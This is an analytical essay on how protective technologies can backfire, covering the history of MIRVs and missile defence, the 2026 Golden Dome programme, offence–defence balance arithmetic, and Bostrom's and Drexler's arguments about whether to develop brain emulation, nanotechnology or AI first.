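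By then both countries were working on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States deployed them on its land-based Minuteman III in 1970 and its submarine-launched Poseidon in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. MIRVs made defence look hopelessly expensive. If a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming warhead, it needs 20 more interceptors for every ten-warhead missile the attacker adds.

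In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. They reduced this to one site each in 1974. The United States completed its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months, while the Soviet Union kept its own.

MIRVs also made attacking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy the other side's 100, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 20. Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser when the United States deployed MIRVs, wrote in 1983 that the only real remedy was to try to eliminate multiple warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

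### Did missile defence cause multiple warheads?

The history of MIRVs is a less clear example of protection provoking a stronger attack than the usual account suggests. In that account, the Soviet Union built a missile defence, the United States invented MIRVs to get through it, and everyone ended up less safe.

John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1968 that the original purpose of MIRV, which puts several warheads on one missile, was to hit more targets. Planners in 1961–62 had identified more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. In 1969 Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, testified that the government had funded MIRV research before it knew about Galosh, the Soviet missile defence system. Leitenberg, in *The Origin of MIRV*, treats this testimony as very strong evidence against the usual story that MIRV was a response to Soviet defences. The National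 Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarises a classified 1976 history from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which also lists a stronger American first strike among the expected benefits.

But officials did use Soviet defences as an argument for MIRVs. McNamara opposed both an American shield and the military's demand for many more missiles, and MIRVs helped him argue against both. They showed that a shield could be overwhelmed, and they added warheads without adding missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), Laird himself wrote in 1985 that MIRVs had been "a needed hedge" against the Soviet system. This doesn't quite contradict his testimony, since a weapon can be started for one reason and win support for another, but it suggests caution about officials' accounts of their motives.

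The best evidence for the usual story comes from the navy. In November 1963 it received permission to define a successor to its Polaris missile, later called Poseidon, that would be better at penetrating defended cities. An air force contractor proposed MIRVs the following summer, and in November 1964 officials told the navy to include them, along with better accuracy for attacking hardened military targets. Missile defence was therefore part of the reason for Poseidon from the beginning. In *The Origins of MIRV*, the nuclear physicist Herbert York, the Pentagon's first head of research, includes changing American views of Soviet defences among several causes of the missile.

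York concluded that nobody could have stopped MIRVs by an administrative decision, because so many separate lines of work were leading to them. For instance, engineers had developed a rocket stage that could release several satellites into different orbits, and a MIRV needs a similar stage. Leitenberg objects that, although engineers supplied the means, officials asked for the weapon. He notes that the Soviet Union had released a second vehicle from an orbiting craft in its early Venus probes but did not turn this technique into MIRVs for more than a decade.

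Institutional self-interest doesn't explain the weapon well either. According to Green and Long's essay for the Stimson Center, much of the air force resisted MIRVs at first, because they meant smaller warheads and weakened the case for buying more missiles. Civilians in the Pentagon had to win the service over, partly by agreeing to fund a very large warhead it wanted. Green and Long conclude that rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the American pursuit of weapons that could destroy silos, and that domestic politics more often hindered it. But the rivalry was broad. It included worries about how allies perceived the nuclear balance, and the Moscow shield was only a small part of it.

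The United States kept deploying MIRVs after the 1972 treaty limited Soviet defences to a token force. This is a rough test, but it suggests that those defences were not the main reason for MIRVs, since American interest should otherwise have faded. Negotiators had already failed to ban MIRVs, with each side making an offer that suited itself. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* describes an American proposal to ban deployment but allow the United States to keep producing and stockpiling a weapon it had already tested, and a Soviet proposal to ban production, which nobody could verify. Both countries' stocks of strategic warheads kept growing into the 1980s.

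This test isn't conclusive, because a weapon gains supporters once it exists. Still, the United States would probably have built MIRVs without any Soviet missile defences, perhaps a little later or in smaller numbers. Decoys are a better example of a direct response to defence, because they have no other use. Air force work on devices to confuse interceptors sped up in 1961, alongside new intelligence estimates of Soviet defences, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*.

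American officials also misjudged the Soviet response to MIRVs. They expected the first Soviet ones in 1971, several years too early, and then underestimated how fast Soviet engineers would improve them. Kienenger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and Kissinger gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority, but instead gave the Soviet Union a chance to overtake the United States. Soviet missiles were larger, so each could eventually carry more or heavier warheads.

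### Star Wars and the end of the treaty

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors based in space. On the morning of Reagan's request, Pentagon officials had told a Senate committee that such exotic technology was a long way off.

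Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan on arms control, proposed in 1985 that any defence should be able to survive an attack on itself and be cheaper to extend than the missiles needed to defeat it. The second requirement matters most for an arms race, because a rival has little reason to compete if one more dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attack. No design met this requirement, and the government ended the programme in 1993 after spending about $30 billion. The dispute over the programme also stopped Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev from agreeing on enormous cuts in their arsenals at Reykjavik in October 1986. They came close, but Gorbachev wanted to confine the American research to laboratories.

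President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build a missile shield against countries such as North Korea. By 2018, the United States and Russia had cut their deployed strategic warheads from roughly 6,000 each to around 1,550, although many critics had expected the withdrawal to start a new race to build more.

Critics of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty were right that Russia would react, but wrong about how. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had approved START II on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. This is a clearer link between missile defence and multiple warheads than anything from the 1960s, although Russia also had financial reasons to keep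 its existing missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new delivery systems, including a manoeuvring glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said they were a response to the American withdrawal.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The latest American plan is far more ambitious than the 2002 shield. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China, and soon named it Golden Dome. That May he said it would take three years, cost $175 billion and protect the country "close to 100%", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for a first working capability in the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035, at a cost of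 $185 billion. The programme had committed all of the nearly $25 billion Congress gave it in 2025, and Senate appropriators wanted an independent estimate of the total cost.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system like the one in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Even this system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says that the budget office is not estimating what he is building. The head of the office's national security division largely agreed, saying "I know nothing about what they're actually building," according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026). The programme had refused to meet his staff, so they estimated the cost of the system described in the order.

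Most of the difference comes from interceptors in space, which account for about 70% of the budget office's acquisition costs. These would hit a missile during the few minutes when its engines are burning, before it releases warheads and decoys. An interceptor has to be nearby to do this, but satellites in low orbit circle the whole planet, so nearly all of them are too far away at any given time. An attacker who doubles the number of missiles launched at once from one region may therefore force the defender to double the entire constellation, which is very far from meeting Nitze's requirement. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

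A missile defence that may never work can still lead adversaries to build stronger forces. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that adversaries plan for what a defence might become as well as what it can do now, because new missiles take years to build. McNamara reasoned this way in the 1960s when he wanted MIRVs in case the Soviet Union later built a larger defence. Lamb and Grego expect adversaries to respond with more warheads, weapons that evade the defence and weapons that attack its satellites. They add that a defence with only minutes to act would have to be highly automated, so a mistake in a crisis could turn into a war faster.

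The easiest response to missile defence is to load more warheads onto existing missiles. Russia can now do this legally because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome an "obvious threat to strategic stability", according to Reuters' *US ‘Golden Dome’ plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, so this one is weak evidence of what either country will build.

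It is hard to blame Golden Dome for everything that follows, because China was already expanding its arsenal rapidly several years before Trump's order, though earlier American defences may have been one of its reasons. In *Risks of Racing*, Tiedens (2026) finds that Russian and Chinese perceptions of threat are "relatively inelastic" because of domestic factors and long-standing distrust. If so, the two countries may build much the same weapons with or without an American shield. The shield would then do less harm than Lamb and Grego expect, but giving it up would also win little restraint from Russia and China.

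### The case for missile defence

Most supporters of limited defences don't claim they could stop a full Russian attack. According to the Missile Defense Agency's official history, Congress made it national policy in 1999 to defend against a limited attack, "whether accidental, unauthorized or deliberate". The threat of retaliation can't prevent an accidental launch, and it may not deter a rogue officer or a dictator who expects to die anyway. *In Defense of Missile Defense*, a post on the blog Naval Gazing, argues that leaders who can stop a few incoming missiles have more time to find out what happened, and that this lowers the risk of escalation.

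The existing system fits this purpose fairly well in theory. Since 2004 the United States has relied on interceptors in Alaska and California, which now number 44, to hit warheads as they coast through space. Even a moderate attack would overwhelm these interceptors, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026), which favours stronger defences. The interceptors have hit their targets in only a little over half of their tests.

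Other interceptors have done much better in war. Iran attacked Israel in April 2024 with more than 300 drones and missiles, including over 100 ballistic missiles, and Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of them. Few people were hurt, and Israel's reply was small, partly because its allies could urge it to treat the successful defence as a victory. The defence probably helped to prevent a larger war. In Ukraine, American-made Patriot batteries have shot down Russian ballistic missiles that would otherwise have hit Kyiv.

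These successes carry over only partly to nuclear war. In June 2025, Iran fired around 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, which said it stopped nearly 90% of them. That would mean about 55 got through. They carried conventional explosives and killed around 30 people, but 55 nuclear warheads would have destroyed the country. Long-range missiles are also harder to stop because they are faster, and because in space a light decoy travels along the same path as a heavy warhead.

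Attackers adapt in conventional wars too. In October 2024, Iran left out the slow drones it had used in its earlier attack on Israel and fired only ballistic missiles. Dozens of the nearly 200 missiles got through. Israel was still much better off with its interceptors than without them. Iran already wanted to fire, so the interceptors were unlikely to provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The argument against a national nuclear shield is strongest where each side deters the other and the shield could undermine that deterrence.

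A country that builds a limited missile shield has difficulty convincing others that it will stay limited. Around 2002 China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, so a few dozen interceptors meant to stop North Korean missiles could matter a great deal to China. They mattered much less to Russia, which had thousands of warheads.

### No technology has a single offence–defence balance

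The offence–defence balance is the cost of a given attack compared with the cost of defending against it. A 2026 essay from The Course Correct, mainly about AI and biotechnology, argues that it is a mistake to speak of one balance for a technology or for the world, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom and what the attacker wants.

The essay illustrates this with imaginary countries. Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, and attacking would cost it three times what defending would cost Nationplace, a 3:1 ratio that favours defence. If Countryland wanted all the territory, Nationplace's small army would have to spread out, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. A defence that is good only against the smaller attack could therefore tempt Countryland into the larger one.

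Nationplace might also attack Countryland, which is exposed. That attack would cost a sixth as much as the defence, a ratio of 1:6. The essay multiplies the two ratios to get a compound balance of 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2, and concludes that the situation favours attack. Countryland then fortifies its borders, which makes an attack by Nationplace as expensive as the defence:

| | Countryland attacks Nationplace | Nationplace attacks Countryland | Compound balance |
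|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fortifications | 3:1 | 1:6 | 1:2 |
| After the fortifications | 3:1 | 1:1 | 3:1 |

Between these two countries, defence now has the advantage. But the third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. It has never used them against Countryland because the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's fortifications would now help keep an epidemic inside Countryland, so attacking has become safer for Stateground. In the essay's example, the assumed ratio between these two is 1:50. The geometric mean of this and the 3:1 above is √(3 × 1/50), which is about 0.24, or roughly 1:4, so the system as a whole favours attack.

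Some of these steps depend on how the essay combines ratios. It multiplies them, a method it credits to a 1998 article by the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, and says that a result of 1:2 gives both countries a reason to attack. The ratios alone don't show this. Suppose attacking would cost Countryland 12 and defending would cost it 6, while attacking would cost Nationplace 1 and defending would cost it 4. The ratios are still 12:4 and 1:6, and they still multiply to 1:2, but Countryland can defend more cheaply than it can attack. A compound balance below 1 guarantees only that at least one country can attack more cheaply than it can defend. Similarly, the 3:1 balance after the fortifications guarantees only that at least one country can defend more cheaply than it can attack.

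The averaging is weaker, and the essay calls the right method an open question. Because one of the two figures is 3:1, the average favours attack whenever the other is below 1:3, so the conclusion depends on the invented figure of 1:50. The average also leaves out the conflict between Nationplace and Stateground. Someone who cared only about the most dangerous pair would report 1:50 instead.

The point about Stateground, that a defence against one country can make attack easier for another, holds however one adds up the balances. Missile defence can do something similar with only two countries. A shield makes its owner harder to attack, but it also weakens retaliation, which makes it less dangerous for the owner to attack. Anyone who counts only the first effect will think the shield is purely defensive.

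The essay goes too far in concluding that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation. Submarines that an enemy could not find were an innovation, and they did a lot to make second-strike forces secure. Even the imaginary case has technical remedies as well as diplomatic ones, since Countryland could spend its money on protection against disease.

### When a rival gambles on unsafe technology

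A rival may also respond by using a technology before it is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a mathematical model in which two competing states, a leader and a laggard, decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. Both states bear those risks, as they would if a weapon started a war by accident.

In the model, if the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners and gambles on gaining an advantage. Catching up would then lower the shared risk, because the laggard would no longer need to gamble. So a leader that pulls slightly further ahead of a bitter rival could make both states less safe, while the same lead over a weak or less hostile rival might make them safer.

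The model also shows how safety research can backfire through risk compensation, which means taking more risks because an activity has become safer. Suppose two states hold back a technology because each deployment would carry a 10% chance of a shared catastrophe. Researchers then reduce the chance to 4%, which both states consider acceptable, so they deploy it. If the two risks are independent, the total risk rises from zero to 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. If both states had already been using the technology, the same research would have cut the total risk from 19% to 7.8%. A funder therefore can't tell whether the research helps without knowing whether the states would have deployed the technology anyway.

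## Brain emulation before artificial intelligence

A missile shield can leave its owner less safe because of how rivals respond. Research on a protective technology can backfire even without rivals, if it produces a dangerous technology first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined a proposal with this weakness, which was to copy human brains into computers before anyone built a powerful AI from scratch. Supporters expected a digital human to be easier to trust than a new kind of mind.

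### What copying a brain would take

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that works the same way as a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. By this definition, a language model trained on someone's diary is only a simulation. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably generate a false one.

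Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a model, and having enough computing power to run the model. To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. Modellers turn the diagram into equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. To emulate a human brain, a computer has to run these equations for 86 billion neurons.

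Translation may be the hardest step, because images of dead tissue don't show how the tissue behaved. Electron microscopes reveal the shape of a connection between neurons but little of its chemistry, which affects how strong the connection is. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't emulate the worm faithfully. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording activity in living brains as a separate requirement. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

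According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom pointed out that the order in which the technologies needed for brain emulation mature affects how much warning people get. If computing power came last, the first emulations would be slow and expensive, and people could watch them improve. If the brain model came last, there might already be enough cheap computers to run thousands of copies.

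### Why a digital human might be safer

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulations over AI and had doubts about each. One is that people have long experience of how human minds behave. But this experience wouldn't cover an emulation modified to be cleverer, and engineers might be able to design an AI they can understand.

Emulations might also inherit human values. But preserving a person's values could require a more accurate copy than preserving their ability to do useful work, so a company might start selling emulations that can work but lack the person's values. Even a perfect copy would be only as good as the person copied, and people with great power over others have often behaved badly.

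The third possible advantage is a slower transition. If emulations were faster and more numerous than people but not cleverer, governments might have longer to react. Bostrom wasn't sure that the transition would be slower, and he worried that a slow one would leave several competing powers in place.

Even if all three advantages are real, someone would probably still build AI after emulation, perhaps with emulations doing the research, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom saw reasons to expect the second to be milder than a direct transition to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have a smaller advantage over them, and they might be better than biological humans at controlling it. The group that developed emulation might also have a long enough lead to build AI without rushing. He concluded that emulation probably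 lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk over both is unclear.

### What half-finished research would produce

Technology coupling is a more serious problem for the proposal. Work on one technology can bring a second closer, because the second is either a necessary step toward the first or an obvious next use of the same knowledge.

Brain emulation seems to have this problem. Long before researchers can copy a person's whole brain, they might work out how the cortex learns, and engineers could build that method into a machine. Bostrom called the result neuromorphic AI, AI that borrows from the brain without copying any particular one. It would have some of the brain's abilities without a person's values. Its builders might also understand it less well than an AI they had designed themselves, since they could copy a mechanism without knowing why it works.

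*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, argues that solving nearly all of the emulation problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad, and that a project that makes any real progress will probably stop somewhere in that range. A commenter mostly agreed, but thought that mapping whole brains could be positive on balance. This distinction is useful because "emulation research" includes very different activities. A wiring diagram alone is less likely to yield a new AI method than a theory of how the brain learns.

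### A calculation with two transitions

These considerations can be combined using invented numbers. Suppose that building AI first carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that brain-inspired AI carries a 45% risk. Emulation carries a 10% risk when it arrives, and the later transition to AI carries a 15% risk, half the risk of building AI first, because the emulations help. The chance of surviving both emulation and the later transition is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the total risk is 23.5%.

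If promoting emulation leads to brain-inspired AI with probability p, and otherwise to a successful emulation, it lowers the risk when

0.45p + 0.235(1 − p) < 0.30,

which gives p < 0.065 / 0.215, or about 30%.

This threshold is very sensitive to how much the emulations help with the second transition:

| Risk of the second transition | Total risk with emulation first | Promoting emulation helps if the chance of brain-inspired AI is below |
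|---|---|---|
| 15% | 23.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 28% | 12% |
| 30% | 37% | never |

If the second transition is more dangerous than about 22%, promoting emulation increases the risk even if there is no coupling at all.

The calculation also favors emulation because it leaves out the possibility that the effort changes nothing and ordinary AI still arrives first. Suppose ordinary AI would come first without the effort. On the original figures, each percentage point of probability moved from ordinary AI to emulation cuts the total risk by 0.065 points, while each point moved to brain-inspired AI adds 0.15. To reduce the total risk, the effort therefore has to be at least 2.3 times as likely to produce an emulation in time as to produce brain-inspired AI. If it has a 5% chance of producing an emulation in time, its chance of producing brain-inspired AI has to be below about 2.2%.

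Bostrom thought the case for promoting brain emulation was stronger for people who were pessimistic about humans learning to control AI and less worried about brain-inspired AI or a second transition, from emulation to AI. He also thought it was stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a modest push is unlikely to reverse the order if one is decades ahead of the other.

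### The route nobody planned for

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They suggested that if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons is enough, computers could emulate a human brain before the middle of the century and the brains of small mammals one or two decades earlier. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom ruled out human brain emulation within about 15 years. He expected AI to arrive first even if emulation research went quickly, because partial results would make brain-inspired AI possible.

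Other forecasts from the period put the two technologies a few decades apart at most. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* (McAleese, 2022) cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* reports that Sandberg's median date for the technology needed for emulation was 2064.

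Then engineers trained large neural networks to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and the networks became able to write programs, answer questions and hold conversations. People will keep arguing about whether these systems match human intelligence, but they are much closer to it than any emulation is. Bostrom predicted the order correctly, but his reason seems to have been wrong. Language models use artificial neurons, an idea drawn from biology in the mid-twentieth century, but their designers did not need a brain scan or a partly finished emulation.

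*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. Two were strongly influenced, the neural network itself and the convolutional network used for images, and five were weakly influenced. The other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, were not influenced at all. The author wrote this part of the memo mostly with the AI model Claude and presents it as a rough estimate. The tally also understates the importance of neuroscience because it counts every innovation equally, even though the other 19 would mean little without the neural network.

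The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would speed up AI by less than a day for each year remaining until AI matches human abilities. Its central case assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, which gives about 0.2% of a year. Its high case gives about four days.

That is good evidence that coupling is weak now, but not that Bostrom was wrong to worry in 2014. Nobody knew then whether AI would depend on some undiscovered principle of how the brain works, so finding one might have saved decades. Once engineers had another way to build AI, the same discovery would have helped them much less. Coupling between two technologies can therefore weaken over time, and a funder who relies on an old estimate may reject a project that has become harmless.

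AI now advances brain mapping more than brain mapping advances AI. Zanichelli and colleagues report that mapping and checking one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, partly because AI took over much of the tracing. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust that estimated mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. He now thinks the whole job could take about five years and cost $100 million, thanks to an AI tracing tool from Google and better ways to enlarge and label tissue.

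### Flies in 2026

The most advanced work is on fruit flies. In September 2026, researchers published a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. The connectome took ten years, including 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two days after publication, a graduate student, Evan Smith, used a simulation of the nervous system to steer a fly around the game Minecraft, with help only from the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

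Earlier in the year, the company Eon Systems connected a model of a female fly's brain to a virtual body. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes a cycle that repeats every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches food or gets dust on its antennae, the program sends a current into the matching sensory neurons. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when they pass a threshold. The program then reads a few output neurons, which control turning, forward speed and feeding. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, compared with about 140,000 in the fly's.

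None of this amounts to copying a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations that spread online after the September release and found that most of those with available code don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Even the better scientific models mostly leave out learning. The 2024 Berkeley fly model reproduced feeding and grooming responses, but according to Schons it did so with most of the virtual brain silenced.

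Emulation of mammal brains is much further behind. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as a human brain has, but they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Their model took about 120 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

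*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes Schons's own forecast of a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He adds that the human one could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. His central dates are close to those in the 2008 roadmap, so the emulation forecast hasn't failed, and its date hasn't kept slipping as it does for some promised technologies. Emulation lost its place in the plan because AI progressed so quickly.

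### Which parts of the argument events have tested

Emulation now looks very unlikely to come before AI, and highly capable AI has turned out not to need detailed knowledge of the brain. But nobody seriously tried to develop emulation first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. We therefore don't know how much brain-inspired AI an Apollo-sized programme would have produced. We also don't know whether an emulation would be safer than an AI, or whether a second transition would be milder, because there is no human emulation to test.

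In one respect, however, the case for emulation has become stronger since 2014, although this hardly matters if emulation can't arrive in time. Bostrom worried that people would understand brain-inspired AI less well than AI they had designed, but engineers now have a poor understanding of ordinary AI too. They design how a language model learns, but they don't write the rules it ends up following, and they understand those rules poorly. In the calculation, ordinary AI might now carry a risk of 40% instead of 30%, and the second transition 20% instead of 15%. The total risk with emulation first would then be 28%, and promoting emulation would be worthwhile as long as the chance of ending up with brain-inspired AI was no more than 71%.

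Other parts of the case look weaker. Schons says he took up brain emulation mainly to make AI safer and is now less certain it would help, given how fast AI is developing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would need around 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour to run. That is 40 to 200 times the cost of hiring the same person, depending on how fast the emulation runs. The emulation might also be untrustworthy. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how people think, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how brain connections change could be "effectively drunk or insane".

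The memo also argues that language models already contain a rich account of human values, because they learn from so much human writing. That weakens the case for emulating a person in order to study them. But such an account doesn't fulfill the original hope of a mind that has human values, since a model can describe honesty very well without being honest.

According to the memo, emulation might still matter if governments agreed to stop AI development and the agreement was likely to break down. Suppose emulations would take T months to build after the halt begins, and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months sooner then raises the chance of finishing before the halt collapses by about hΔe^(−hT). This gain is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With the memo's value of 12 months for T and its guess that $100 million spent now would save 0.3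 months, the gain is at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percentage points. The 0.3-month figure has the least evidence behind it, and the gain would be larger if early spending saved more time.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's 2002 argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology contained an exception for brain emulation, which he then called uploading. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he saw no good reason to develop it first. But he thought it would greatly help with uploading. Anyone who thought it important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds therefore had a reason to want nanotechnology earlier, despite its dangers, and might prefer that it come before superintelligence.

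AI is now well ahead of nanotechnology, and nobody has built the self-copying machines that worried Bostrom. This is because AI was profitable and nanotechnology was difficult; plans to develop them in a safe order had little to do with it. His main claim remains untested, since no superintelligence has had to defend anyone against nanotechnological weapons.

Opinion has moved toward delay, mainly because people now think AI is more dangerous. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about 1 percentage point. On those figures, bringing AI forward would make sense only if it could remove other dangers that add more than 1 point a year. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the total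 risk from all dangers other than AI, including engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, at about 9% for the century, or 0.09 points a year if the risk is spread evenly. The Open Philanthropy model was close to break-even because it started from a 5% risk from AI, so each year of research had much less risk to remove. McAleese's 50% guess would have to be several times too high to change the answer.

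In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei gives a counterargument in favour of reaching AI sooner. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations spreading through space, so something may usually stop them from getting that far. A runaway AI is an unlikely cause, because it would probably spread too, and we would see it. If something else destroys civilisations before they build powerful AI, the dangers that come before AI deserve more weight, and there is more reason to hurry. A commenter replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising anything. Another possibility is that life rarely starts, in which case the lack of visible civilisations isn't evidence about our future.

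Against the 2002 argument, Nielsen objects that even if the other dangers are large, an early superintelligence reduces them only if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it brought nanotechnological weapons forward by more than the defences against them, the exposure window would grow. Nielsen still finds it increasingly plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies, which he calls unsettling.

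## Starting dangerous research early so that society prepares

Whereas Bostrom's 2002 argument was about which dangerous technology should come first, Eric Drexler's was about when to start work on a single one. Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, concluded that serious research on it should begin at once because it is so dangerous. He reasoned that only a large and visible effort would make society prepare.

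### The argument in seven steps

Bostrom included the argument in *Superintelligence*, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, reproduces it. In paraphrase:

1. The technology carries great risks.
2. People can reduce those risks only by preparing seriously for some time.
3. They will not prepare seriously until much of society believes that the technology is coming.
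4. Much of society will not believe this until a large research effort is under way.
5. The earlier the effort starts, the longer it takes, because researchers have less to build on.
6. An early start therefore leaves more time to prepare, which lowers the risk.
7. So the effort should start immediately.

The first five steps are empirical claims, although calling a risk "great" is partly a value judgement. The last two are inferences, and the conclusion also assumes that an early start has no other serious drawbacks.

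The claim that preparation has to wait for broad public belief looks too strong. The new encryption that Sandberg favours as protection against quantum computers was standardised without much public interest. The American standards agency began looking for suitable methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, before any quantum computer could break the old encryption. But that work mostly needed cryptographers and software companies, while preparing for AI may need laws and treaties, which are harder to get without public support.

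The claim that an earlier effort takes longer matters most, because an effort can take longer and still finish sooner. Suppose a late effort would start in year 10 and take ten years, while an early effort would start in year 0 and take 16 years because the tools are worse. In either case, serious preparation would begin three years after the research starts.

| | Research starts | Preparation begins | Danger arrives | Time to prepare |
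|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | Year 10 | Year 13 | Year 20 | 7 years |
| Early start | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 16 | 13 years |
| Early start that sets off a race | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 8 | 5 years |

Drexler's argument holds in the second row, even though the danger arrives four years sooner. In the third row, the early effort attracts investors and rivals who halve the time the work takes, so society has less time to prepare than if everyone had waited. With the same three-year lag in both cases, an early start helps only if the early effort takes longer than the late one would.

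This objection assumes that the early start causes the race. If a late effort would also set off a race and take five years instead of ten, society would have only two years to prepare, and starting early would be better again. Someone using Drexler's argument therefore has to forecast how much investment the early effort would add to what would have come anyway.

The table also leaves out preparation that doesn't depend on public attention. A small number of researchers worked on AI safety for years before most people had heard of it. If danger arrives sooner, they have less time for this early work, and the longer period of public preparation has to make up for the loss.

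### Candour and second-guessing

Drexler's argument is an example of second-guessing, because it recommends research for the reaction the research would provoke. Bostrom had doubts about this practice and, according to Häggström, warned that other people will ignore, misunderstand or distort any message that enters politics, or use it for their own purposes. This is a reason to think about reactions in advance, but also to doubt that anyone can predict them.

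Bostrom objected on moral grounds that people who try to outwit each other gain little overall and make it harder to learn what anyone really thinks. He wrote that if everyone did this, it would "kill candor". Häggström calls a world in which people say only what is strategically useful a "nightmare scenario".

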